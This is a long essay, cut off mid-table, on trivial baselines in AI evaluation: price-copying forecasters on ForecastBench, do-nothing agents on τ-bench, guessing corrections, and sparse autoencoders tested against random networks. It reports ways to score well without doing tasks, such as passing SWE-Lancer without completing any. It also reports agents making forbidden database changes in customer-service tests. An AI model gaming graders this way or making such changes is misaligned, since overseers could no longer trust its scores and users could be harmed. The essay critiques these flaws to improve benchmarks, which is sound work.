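Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum author, used the benchmark's public code in *The Copier Line* to work out what its market scores measure. For each market question, the main leaderboard subtracts the squared error of the market price from that of the forecast, so a negative score means the forecast was more accurate than the price. If the price is 70% and a forecaster says 80%, the score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05 if the event happens and 0.64 − 0.49 = 0.15 if it does not. A forecaster who always submitted the market price would score zero.

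To turn the average of these differences into a number out of 100, the benchmark adds C, the market's average squared error over the whole pool of questions:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

On 11 August 2026, C was 0.0769. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 on their 57 resolved market questions, compared with 0.1003 for the market. Their adjusted score is therefore −0.0173 and their index is 75.6. Their squared error was 17% lower than the market's, which is a skill score of 0.17.

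The adjustment makes it possible to compare forecasters who answered different questions. This is necessary because the superforecasters of 2024 and the latest AI systems have no questions in common, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds note in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. When forecasters answered the same questions, the adjustment subtracts the same amount from each score, so ranking them by gain over the price gives the same order as ranking them by Brier score. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) confirmed this in 25 rounds of data.

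Comparing forecasters' gains over the price across different sets of questions is fair only if those gains do not depend on how hard the questions are. Dominus found that they do, with forecasters doing better relative to the market when the price is close to 50%. But the effect is small for strong forecasters, and correcting for it changes the superforecasters' score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

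The index is also a poor measure of progress over time. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed. It fell because C rose by 37% as harder questions resolved. A rise in C lowers every forecaster's index but doesn't change the ranking on any given day.

### The claim of parity and the reply

On 16 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In one-sided tests of the hypothesis of equal accuracy, the p-value was 0.41 for the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which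 only one other AI system, an anonymous entry, had done before. The institute considered this important because market questions often require judgement about novel events, whereas dataset questions reward looking up figures and past rates.

High p-values like these do not establish that two forecasters are equally good, because a small or noisy test can also miss a real difference. This test has little data on human forecasters. Dominus estimates the superforecasters' gain over the market price at 0.0173, with a 95% interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354, so an AI system could be noticeably better or worse than they are without the test detecting it. FRI acknowledged the large overlap between the confidence intervals and read the results as a sign of parity, not of an AI lead. It also warned that its superforecaster data dated from 2024 and that statistical extrapolation from them becomes less reliable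 with time.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied eight days later in *Not So Fast*. It objected that FRI was comparing steadily improving machines with forecasts made in July 2024 by people working "largely alone, with minimal updating". It also complained that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, were effectively dataset questions.

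The objection to the old data is sound, and FRI had made it too. The description of the superforecasters' work is less accurate. They had nine days, and about halfway through they entered a group stage in which they could read and discuss each other's forecasts and reasons, as Karger and colleagues describe. The superforecasters did forecast only once, but so do AI systems on each market question. The comparison also favours the humans in one way, because their score is the median of a group, which is usually more accurate than its individual members, as a reader of FRI's earlier post *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out. However, Cassi and xAI also combine several forecasts.

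Good Judgment's more important objection was that nobody had checked whether the top systems were mostly repeating the market, as one model, GPT-4.5, had. FRI had earlier found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. If the forecasts were the prices plus unrelated departures, the departures would have a standard deviation about 11% as large as that of the prices, or about four percentage points if the prices had a standard deviation of 35 points.

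### What copying the price would score

Dominus approached this by calculating the price-copying score, the index of a forecaster who submits exactly the price in the prompt. It is lower than the score for the market price on the due date, because the price in the prompt is ten days older. On 3,175 resolved questions for which both prices are known, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767, so ten days of news improved the score by 0.0076. Adding this to C gives

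100 × (1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) = 70.93

The table shows where this falls among the other scores on market questions.

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| FRI's baseline models without the price | 51.5 |
| FRI's baseline models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copy of the price in the prompt | 70.93 |
| Copy of the price on the due date | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters, July 2024 | 75.6 |
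| Cassi, May 2026 | 76.6 |

The baseline models are ordinary language models that FRI runs itself, on the same questions with and without the market price. Seeing the price improved their score in 29 of 30 runs, and the median improvement was 15.7 points. But they would have scored higher by submitting the price unchanged. The models' index of 68.1 corresponds to a squared error of 0.102, and the price's index of 70.93 corresponds to 0.085, so the models' adjustments to the price added about 0.017 to the error.

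When they aren't shown the price, these models hardly beat a forecaster who always says 50%, and even that baseline is too easy to beat. On Metaculus, about 70% of questions resolve "no". If the same were true of ForecastBench's market questions, a forecaster who always said 30% would score 54.

Almost all of the baseline models' score of 68.1 came from information in the prompt, so a reader who saw only the score might wrongly conclude that the models were fairly good forecasters. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard in August, 204 scored at or below 70.93. Dominus recommends that FRI mark the price-copying score on the leaderboard, and argues that other benchmarks need an equivalent whenever the prompt supplies most of the answer, for example when a medical test includes the relevant guideline.

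### Testing 527 entries at once

Dominus then tested whether each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions was significantly better or worse than the market. The test redrew each entry's questions at random 2,000 times and recalculated the average adjusted score each time. Without correction, an entry differs significantly from the market if the middle 95% of these averages all lie on the same side of zero. On this uncorrected test, 437 entries were worse than the market and two were better: Cassi's submission of 10 May 2026, with an adjusted score of −0.0220, and the superforecasters.

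Two winners is about what luck would produce. Without the 437 entries that clearly lost to the market, 90 remain that might be exactly as good as the market. If all 90 were, about 2.5% of them, or 2.2 entries, would still seem significantly better by chance.

To allow for this, Dominus used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which aims to limit false discoveries to about 5% of all discoveries. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5%/527, the second with twice that, and so on. The largest p-value below its threshold counts as a discovery, along with all the smaller ones. The first threshold is 0.000095, but Cassi's p-value was 0.004 and the superforecasters' was 0.017. A p-value of 0.004 could count as a discovery only if at least 43 entries had results that strong. After correction, none of the 527 entries was significantly better than the market.

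In the other direction, 442 entries were significantly worse after correction, slightly more than the 437 before it. The number rose because the corrected threshold increases with each discovery. By the 442nd it has reached 0.042, which is looser than the 0.025 that the uncorrected test uses in each direction.

Dominus nevertheless argues that readers can accept the two p-values without correction, because the search through 527 entries did not select those two. FRI had named Cassi in July and Good Judgment had named the superforecasters, weeks before the analysis. The argument is convincing for the superforecasters. They had been the benchmark's human standard since 2024, whatever their score, so their result comes from a single planned test, though it rests on 57 questions from one round. The argument is much weaker for Cassi, because FRI named it for coming first on the leaderboard, and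 Dominus's data include the results that put it there. If 90 entries had no advantage over the market and their results were independent, the best of them would have a p-value of 0.004 or lower about 30% of the time.

Dominus writes that 442 forecasters did worse than the price "they were handed", but the adjusted score used in the tests compares them with the price on the due date. A system that copied the price in its prompt perfectly would have an average adjusted score of about +0.0076, and over thousands of questions it could easily count as significantly worse. The 442 may therefore include entries that did no better or worse than the price they received. The finding that no entry was significantly better also might not hold against the price in the prompt, which is older and easier to beat.

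FRI told Dominus that the newer price, from the due date, is the appropriate standard for systems on the main leaderboard because they have tools. This is reasonable for a system that can look up the current price, but less so for a model that sees only its prompt.

### Forecasts that resemble the price

Among the top 30 entries, one anonymous system was within half a percentage point of a market price on 67% of questions, and another on 58%. These matches do not show how the systems arrived at their forecasts, and Dominus claims only a resemblance. The outside developers do not publish their prompts. A system could have used the price in its prompt, looked up a newer one, or reached the same number independently. Half of the market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, so any sensible forecaster will often be close to the market.

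The company behind Cassi told Bastani and colleagues that the system first makes its own forecast from recent news and several models, then compares it with the market price. If the two differ a lot, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. An earlier version's Brier score was nearly 0.01 better with this step than without it, twice the gap between Cassi and the superforecasters in August. Cassi's rank therefore depends partly on the market price, but the system does more than repeat that price.

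The superforecasters saw the prices as well. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Using a good public estimate is part of forecasting well, and someone who needs a probability has no reason to object to it. But access to the price makes it harder to tell how well an AI system would forecast on a question that has no market.

### Professionals, interest rates and leakage

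Metaculus runs a tournament in which it hides the human forecasts, so AI systems cannot copy them. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten bots on 99 questions in the spring of 2026. Metaculus chose the ten bots by their results on other questions, so the comparison avoids the selection problem in Cassi's case. The bots could still search the web, where they may have found prices for some of the same events.

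The professionals were ahead by 1.25 points per question, with a one-sided p-value of 0.247. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome, so a lead of 1.25 points means the professionals typically gave that outcome a probability about 1.3% higher in relative terms, such as 50.6% instead of 50%. A year earlier their lead had been 20 points, or about 22%. By the summer of 2026 it had fallen to 0.26 points, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935, according to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). Good Judgment had cited the professionals' large lead over the bots in its July reply, and these results have made that argument out of date. Individual professionals kept more of an advantage. Nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

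Some informed observers have also changed their minds. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI systems were now close to top human performance, which he had denied a year earlier. However, he now works with a company that develops such systems.

The Financial Times compared how well an AI system, the market and superforecasters had predicted the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI only matched the market. In its reasoning for the April 2026 meeting, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". The newspaper concluded that the system could not yet identify where the market was wrong.

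Good Judgment contrasts this with the record of the superforecasters, whom an earlier Financial Times article found to be 30% more accurate than futures markets on the Federal Reserve's decisions in 2024 and 2025, according to Good Judgment's *Featured > Alternative data*. But the Federal Reserve makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, and some of the success came from extreme confidence. Before the cut of September 2025, the superforecasters gave it a probability of 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. Suppose the market's figure was 92% and this was the true probability. A forecaster who says 100% then improves on the market's Brier score by 0.0064 each time the event happens and does worse by 0.154 each time it does not. One miss cancels the gains from 24 successes, so a record of 16 decisions may not include the miss that would reverse the result.

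The AI part of the newspaper's test has another weakness: the researchers ran it on decisions whose outcomes were already public. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2026) warn that later information can leak into such tests in many ways, which makes the results hard to trust, and that good test results may not carry over to real forecasting. The Financial Times took precautions based on the model's training cutoff date. But Karger and colleagues point out that the cutoff dates developers give are often estimates, and that later stages of training may add newer information. A system that searches the web can also find a page that someone edited after the event. As with the trading agents, possible leakage makes a failure to beat the market more credible than a success would have been.

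ForecastBench avoids these problems by collecting forecasts before the events, but which questions get scored can still depend on their outcomes. A question about whether something will happen by December will usually resolve in August only if the event has already happened. "Yes" answers are therefore too common among questions that resolve early, and a forecaster who leans towards "yes" will seem to beat the market. This could affect the newest entries, whose market scores are based on the questions that have resolved within a few months.

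### Losing to the price and still improving it

A forecast that is less accurate than the price may still be useful in combination with it. Suppose that an analyst starts from the price and moves a fraction w of the way towards the AI's forecast. With e and d as before, the expected squared error is

E[e²] − 2wE[ed] + w²E[d²]

The best fraction is w = E[ed]/E[d²]. If E[ed] is positive, some mixture of the price and the forecast scores better than the price alone. The forecast alone beats the price only if E[ed] is more than half of E[d²]. For example, suppose the price has a Brier score of 0.080, the AI typically differs from it by ten points, so that E[d²] = 0.010, and E[ed] is 0.003. The AI alone scores 0.080 − 0.006 + 0.010 = 0.084, which is worse than the price. Moving 30% of the way from the price to the AI's forecasts gives 0.0791, which is slightly better. The Clark-West test measures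 the same quantity, E[ed], for exchange rates.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that its AI system did slightly worse than the market on 1,610 questions from a busy prediction market, but that an average of the system's forecasts and the market's was more accurate than the market alone.

Vaticinus Research, whose staff develop forecasting systems, looked for the same effect in FRI's baseline models by fitting two regressions. One predicts outcomes from the price alone, and the other also uses the model's forecast. It then measured how much the second regression increased the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. Even a useless forecast improves the fit by 1/(2N) on average with N questions, so it subtracted that amount. This reduced the average gain from 0.0046 to 0.0012, and the gain did not grow between the 2024 and 2026 models. For 23 individual superforecasters,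 the corrected gain was 0.091, equivalent to raising the probability of the actual outcome by about 10% in relative terms.

The contrast between the models and the superforecasters is probably overstated. Many of the baseline runs gave the model no current news, and a model that knows nothing later than its training data is unlikely to improve on a live market price. The superforecasters seem to have had newer information than the price they were compared with. That price had a Brier score of 0.131 on their questions, but Dominus gives 0.100 for the price on the due date on almost the same set, so Vaticinus Research apparently used the price from ten days earlier. The superforecasters worked during those ten days, when they could read the news and see the market move. Their lead in Brier score is 0.044 over the older price and 0.017 over the newer one.

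Systems from outside developers, many of which search the web, had an average gain of 0.0040. This is larger than the baseline models' gain, but it almost disappears when the best round is excluded. Vaticinus Research therefore treats it as a hypothesis that research adds more than model size.

All the ForecastBench evidence on human forecasters comes from July 2024. FRI planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which could compare people and current systems on the same questions, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. On 19 November, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and his evidence from ForecastBench was still the July post.

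## Agent benchmarks on which doing nothing earns points

Just as an AI forecaster can earn a good score by copying the market price, a program can earn points on some tests of AI agents by doing nothing. An agent benchmark gives a model a goal and some tools, such as a web browser or access to a company's records, and lets it take many steps. Agents can reach the same goal by different routes, so developers often grade only the result, comparing the final state of the files, web pages or records with the correct one. An agent that does nothing therefore passes any task where the correct final state is the same as the starting state.

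The software company Sierra released one such benchmark, τ-bench (tau-bench), in June 2024. The agent acts as a customer-service representative for an airline or an online shop, and a language model plays the customer. The agent has a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one the correct actions would have produced. For some tasks, it also checks that the agent's replies contain required text, such as a price.

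Some customers ask for things that the policy forbids. In one task, the customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking and refuse if the ticket is non-refundable. In that case the correct final database is the same as the starting one, and the task requires no particular text, so an agent that never replies passes along with one that checks the ticket and explains the rule.

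### The do-nothing score on τ-bench

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, calculated that an agent that ends every conversation immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6% of the retail tasks. Like the no-change forecast, this agent is right whenever the correct change is zero. Another trivial agent, which replies with the entire database and so includes any required text, scores 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks.

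Zhu and colleagues point out that the do-nothing agent beats one built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they put at 35% on the airline tasks. The gap is less than two tasks, and GPT-4o's score varied with the set-up. A copy of the benchmark's public code page, *τ-bench*, lists GPT-4o at 42% with ordinary tool use, and at 36.5% and 32.5% with two other prompting methods. Four of the six airline scores listed there are below the do-nothing agent's 38%, including the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 36%.

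The do-nothing agent does even better when the benchmark measures reliability. The table shows the average percent chance that an agent passes the same airline task on all of several attempts.

| Agent | One attempt | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 46.0 | 32.6 | 26.3 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 27.3 | 22.0 | 20.0 |
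| GPT-4o-mini | 22.5 | 14.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 |

The do-nothing agent always does the same thing and gets the same result, so its score stays constant as the number of attempts increases, while the real models' scores fall. With two or more attempts, the do-nothing agent scores higher than all of them.

These models could still do things that the do-nothing agent could not. A model that scores 36% passes 18 tasks, perhaps 12 of the 31 that the do-nothing agent fails and 6 of the 19 that the agent passes. It can change bookings, but it loses points by changing them when it should refuse. Similarly, an exchange-rate model can lose to the no-change forecast when its predicted changes contain information but are too large.

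*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) measured how often agents using two older OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, changed the database when the task called for no change. On a later version of the benchmark, without extra safeguards, they did so in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of retail ones. If 38% of the airline tasks still require no change, the agents made a forbidden change in about half of those tasks. Separate scores for tasks that require a change and tasks that do not would reveal these errors, which a single overall score hides. The do-nothing agent would score 0% on the first group and 100% on the second.

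### What later versions changed

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added technical-support tasks on which doing nothing earns no points. A program first creates a fault on the customer's simulated phone, for example by switching on airplane mode, and the agent passes only if the phone works at the end. The developers checked that no task counts as solved until every step of the repair is complete. But they kept the old database check for the airline and retail tasks, and Im still found many among them in which the agent should refuse.

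In March 2026 Sierra released a third version, *𝜏³-Bench*. The announcement describes corrections to the expected actions and stricter grading but does not mention empty responses, so the problem may remain.

The corrections matter for a different reason, which is that errors in the answer key lower the highest score a competent agent can reach, whereas refusal tasks raise the score for doing nothing. *SABER* (2025), an earlier audit, found contradictory booking policies in the airline tasks, and retail tasks in which the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" when several are on file. A cleaned version of the airline test, described on the Princeton page *Benchmark*, keeps only 26 of the 50 tasks. In some of the removed tasks, the answer key required the agent to cancel a flight against the policy, so an agent that followed the policy would fail.

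Developers could remove the do-nothing agent's advantage and still keep the refusal tasks, which test an important skill. They could require the agent to look up the booking and give the customer the correct reason for refusing. τ²-bench already has optional checks on what the agent does and says. Developers could also pair each refusal task with a nearly identical one in which the policy allows the change, and give credit only for passing both. An agent that always refuses or always agrees would then score zero on these pairs.

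A grading rule can also favour a single action by accident. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes an experiment on τ²-bench in which a controller was trained to choose an agent's next action. In all 6,771 decisions, it chose the fixed action that had scored best, which was to hand the customer over to a human. The benchmark gave a score only to conversations that the agent or the customer had ended, and the experiment cut most of them off after a fixed number of turns. A handover ended the conversation immediately, so it was the only action that could score above zero. The controller's uniform choices were therefore not evidence that it had learned nothing. The researchers found the error and concluded that they could not interpret the result.

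The strongest models have since scored well above the do-nothing score. Sierra reported in March 2026 that text agents that reason before replying reached about 85% on the tasks it used to test voice agents. The do-nothing score still matters for smaller models and for measuring progress since 2024. On a test where doing nothing scores 38%, a rise from 42% to 85% would double the raw score but increase the margin over doing nothing from 4 points to 47.

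### A checklist for benchmark developers

Zhu and colleagues turned these problems into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has three parts. The first covers task validity, meaning that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Its checks include whether the task is solvable and whether the agent can see the answers. The second covers outcome validity, meaning that a passing grade shows the agent completed the task. The third covers reporting, including measures of statistical uncertainty and the known effects of any flaws.

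The researchers applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven failed at least one item on task validity, seven failed at least one on outcome validity, and all ten failed at least one on reporting. Because of such flaws, an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, without completing any of its tasks. On KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, weak tests raised the share of programs graded correct by 31 percentage points. On one part of OSWorld, a test of computer use, changes to live websites instead lowered the tested agent's score by 28 points.

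Other failures are minor. MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, lost only one point on task validity, because its instructions omitted the versions of some software. So the finding that seven of ten benchmarks failed does not mean that agents could cheat on all seven. The categories also overlap. The paper's introduction gives the do-nothing agent on τ-bench as an example of poor task validity, yet τ-bench scores 100 out of 100 for task validity on the project's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. The researchers recorded the flaw under outcome validity, where τ-bench scores 50.

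In April 2026, an audit by researchers at Berkeley found that it was possible to score near the maximum on prominent agent benchmarks without solving the tasks.

The checklist asks developers to report the results of trivial agents, such as one that does nothing, as well as a non-AI comparison such as human experts. Nine of the ten benchmarks reported no trivial agent. The exception was GAIA, a test of general assistants, which included results from a search engine. A do-nothing agent costs almost nothing to run because it needs no model. If τ-bench's developers had run one, they would have seen the 38% before they published any scores.

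Automatic graders need a trivial baseline too. Im and a colleague judged whether the agent had followed the airline's or shop's policy in 120 conversations, and Im compared their final labels with the verdicts of four automatic graders, two of them AI judges. The graders agreed with the labels in an estimated 60% to 67% of cases. A rule that always answers "compliant" would have agreed in 69%. The two people agreed with each other in only 74% of cases, even after discussing the criteria, so the graders probably had little room to improve on this question. The AI judges had much more room to improve at detecting forbidden changes to the database, since they passed all 11 conversations in which the human labels confirmed one.

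### Correcting for guessing

On a multiple-choice test, the usual trivial baseline is guessing. With four options, a guesser expects to get 25% right. Suppose a test-taker knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. If c is the chance of a correct guess, the expected score is

score = k + (1 − k)c

Solving for k gives the standard correction for guessing:

k = (score − chance)/(1 − chance)

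A score of 40% on four-option questions becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 20%. This is the earlier skill score with error rates in place of squared errors, since 1 − 0.60/0.75 is also 0.20.

The correction doesn't change the order of models that take the same test, but it changes the size of the gains. On a test with four options, an improvement from 40% to 55% raises the raw score by about a third but doubles the corrected score, from 20% to 40%. The correction also makes tests with different numbers of options easier to compare. A raw score of 40% becomes 20% on a test with four options and 33% on a test with ten.

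If the number of options varies within a test, the chance score is the average probability of guessing each question correctly. On a test with equal numbers of two-option and four-option questions, it is 37.5%. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026) compared several older models with the random-guess rate for its questions. GPT-4o answered 57% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and Claude 3.5 62%. Two smaller models, Mathstral and LLaMA, scored 22% and 31%, not significantly better than guessing.

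The formula assumes that a test-taker either knows the answer or has no idea. Someone who can rule out two of the four options on every question will guess correctly half the time, and so gets the same corrected score as someone who knows a third of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest. The correction also doesn't remove luck. On a 100-question test with four options, a guesser scores 25% on average, with a standard deviation of about 4 points, so a single score of 30% is weak evidence of any knowledge.

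The formula works less well on agent benchmarks. With a do-nothing score of 38%, it turns 56% into 29%, which is a fair summary of the gain over doing nothing. But it turns 36% into −3%, although an agent with that score may have completed a dozen tasks that require real work. A person who doesn't know an answer can still guess and get the chance score, but an agent that tries to help and makes a mistake loses the points it would have earned by doing nothing.

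### Answering without the question

Random guessing is often too weak a baseline, because the options can reveal the answer. The correct option may be longer or more precise than the others, or the wrong ones may resemble each other. To check for this, researchers give a model the options without the question. If it scores better than chance, either the options contain clues or the model saw the test in training.

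*Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Balepur and colleagues in which language models generally beat chance when they saw only the options. The models may have memorised the questions or worked out the missing question, but Balepur and colleagues could not establish exactly how.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) repeated the check with models that reason at length before they answer. These models also beat chance when they saw only the options, but much longer reasoning did not significantly improve that accuracy in the three models tested for this, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a separate experiment, training a model to reason raised its accuracy more when it saw the whole question than when it saw only the options, so better reasoning did more than help the model exploit clues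 in the options.

Clues in the answer options still matter on ordinary tests. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) evaluated 27 models on 15 benchmarks and presented the questions in five ways, some without options. Large models tended to score significantly higher when they could reason after seeing the options than when they had to write their own answers, which the paper attributes to information in the options. Some help from the options is legitimate, since a student can check each proposed answer to an equation by substituting it. But users rarely supply possible answers with their questions, so the score without options is a better guide to how a model will perform in use.

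The options-only score can replace chance in the correction formula. Suppose a model scores 70% on a four-option test and 45% from the options alone. Its corrected score is 60% with chance as the baseline, and (0.70 − 0.45)/(1 − 0.45), or 45%, with the options-only score. The price-copying score can be used the same way for forecasting questions. But the corrected score of 45% may be too low. A model that works out the missing question from the options and then answers it has used real knowledge, and it may not need the clues in the options when it can read the question.

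### Simple agents as a second baseline

Doing nothing and guessing both score far below the maximum on most tests, so even a poor method has plenty of room to beat them. Developers who claim that an elaborate agent is worth its cost also need to compare it with a simple one. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton found that repeated attempts with a plain model rivalled elaborate agents at lower cost.

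Retrying a task can raise the success rate a lot when a program can check the answers, as tests often can for code. If a model solves a task 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of three attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4³, or 94%. Stopping at the first success takes 1.56 attempts on average. An elaborate agent that solves 90% of such tasks for five times the price of one attempt would be a poor choice. In practice the gain from retrying is usually smaller, because a model tends to fail on the same hard tasks each time. Retrying also doesn't help an airline after its agent has cancelled the wrong flight. For tasks like that, the relevant figure is the chance that all three attempts succeed, which is 0.6³, or 22%.

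The Princeton group now runs a public leaderboard that reports costs beside scores. Its *TAU-bench Airline* page covers 26 runs on the original 50 tasks. Some runs used a simple agent that calls the benchmark's tools directly, and others used a general-purpose agent, which *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) identifies in its results. The table compares the two agents for eight models. "High", "medium" and "low" refer to the amount of reasoning a model does.

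| Model | Simple agent | Cost | General-purpose agent | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, high | 56% | $11.36 | 18% | $20.57 |
| o3, medium | 54% | $14.56 | 20% | $45.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | $69.78 | 54% | $180.49 |
| GPT-5, medium | 48% | $23.83 | 30% | $52.78 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 44% | $5.43 | 18% | $10.73 |
| o4-mini, low | 36% | $7.14 | 22% | $20.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | $8.18 | 16% | $17.85 |
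| DeepSeek R1 | 36% | $13.30 | 10% | $30.18 |

The simple agent scored higher than the general-purpose agent with seven of the eight models, and it never cost much more than half as much. The exception was Claude Opus 4.1, which scored four points higher with the general-purpose agent, a difference of two tasks in a single run, and cost $111 more. The comparison somewhat favors the simple agent, which was built for this benchmark, but it shows that a model's score can depend more on the software around it than on the model. DeepSeek V3 with the simple agent scored well above GPT-5 with the general-purpose agent, at about a tenth of the cost.

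The leaderboard has no entry for an agent that does nothing. Such an agent would score 38% at no cost and rank above 13 of the 26 runs, including seven of the eight in the table that used the general-purpose agent. The team has stopped adding new models while it works on measuring reliability, so the results do not include models from 2026.

A simple baseline can also be misleadingly strong. The leaderboard once included another simple agent, which showed the model a few worked examples before each task. In December 2025 the team removed all of that agent's results after finding that the examples included tasks from the test itself. An elaborate agent that scored lower than this baseline might still have been better.

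## Interpretability tools against untrained networks and simple probes

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside AI models. Nobody knows in advance which concepts a language model uses, so researchers must judge tools for finding them by indirect scores. Results from the most popular such tool, the sparse autoencoder, look much less impressive when compared with two baselines, an untrained network and simpler methods for the same task.

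### How a sparse autoencoder works

At every layer, a language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, the list has 2,304 numbers. A single position in the list, or neuron, often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model has more concepts than neurons, so each concept corresponds to a direction, which is a pattern across many neurons. The explanation also assumes that only a few concepts are present at once.

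A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It rewrites the activations x as a sum,

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where each d is a learned direction and each z is its strength. An encoder calculates the strengths from x, and a decoder adds up the directions. Training reduces the error of the sum while keeping most of the strengths at zero. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 directions for Gemma-2-2B, with between 80 and 320 active at a time. Researchers call each direction, together with its strength, a latent, and hope that it stands for one concept, such as legal language. Training needs no labelled examples, because the target is the activations themselves.

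The first score, explained variance, measures how well the sum reproduces the activations. It has the same formula as R-squared, so its baseline is the average activation. Another score, loss recovered, measures how well the language model still predicts the next token when the sum replaces the real activations. Its baseline is the model with those activations set to zero, which is very easy to beat. Suppose the model's prediction loss is normally 2.0, rises to 10.0 with zeros and is 2.4 with the autoencoder. The loss recovered is 1 − 0.4/8, or 95%, although a rise from 2.0 to 2.4 is a serious loss of ability. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. A commenter, leogao, agreed that the zero baseline gives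 misleadingly big numbers.

Researchers also score how easy the latents are to describe. A language model reads the passages that activate a latent most strongly and writes a short description. A model then uses the description to predict which passages in another set activate the latent. If half the passages in that set do, random guessing is right about 50% of the time.

### Networks with random weights

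In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the Pythia models, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of them with random weights. One version had the weights from before training. For two others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, but one of these kept the trained embeddings, which turn each token into a list of numbers. They scored descriptions of 100 latents from each autoencoder.

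The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model. The random networks scored lower in the smallest model, but even there a high score was not reliable evidence that the network had learned anything.

Latents in random networks are easy to describe because random weights still process the same token in much the same way each time. One latent in an untrained network responded to the word "papers", and another to "trainers". Heap and colleagues confirmed that this consistency matters by running a control that gave every occurrence of a token fresh random numbers. Description scores then fell to near chance, even though the rest of the network had its trained weights. The score therefore reflects regularities in the text that survive random processing.

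Trained and random networks had different latents, but the average score did not show this. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. Entropy is zero for a latent that responds to one token and three bits for one that responds equally to eight. It rose from layer to layer in trained networks, while latents in random networks continued to respond to only one or a few tokens. Only trained networks had latents that responded to many tokens and still matched their descriptions.

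The description score also barely changed with the quality of the autoencoder. On a model with a billion parameters, an autoencoder with very few latents reproduced the activations clearly worse than the standard one, but its descriptions scored about as well.

A high score on an untrained network shows that the metric is weak, just as the do-nothing agent's score on τ-bench showed that the scoring rule was weak. It doesn't show that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks, and Heap and colleagues do not claim this. Other metrics can distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks.

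### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model and made part of the autoencoder random instead. In one version, they fixed the directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In a second, they trained the directions but left the encoder random. In a third, they let the directions move only a limited distance from their random starting values.

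Besides reconstruction and descriptions, the researchers used two tests of whether latents match concepts. The probing test picks the one latent that best separates texts with and without a concept, such as positive reviews, and measures how accurately it classifies texts. The editing test replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit should make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at making the intended change and at leaving other facts unchanged, so an edit that has no effect scores about 0.5.

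| Measure | No-skill score | Partly random autoencoder | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
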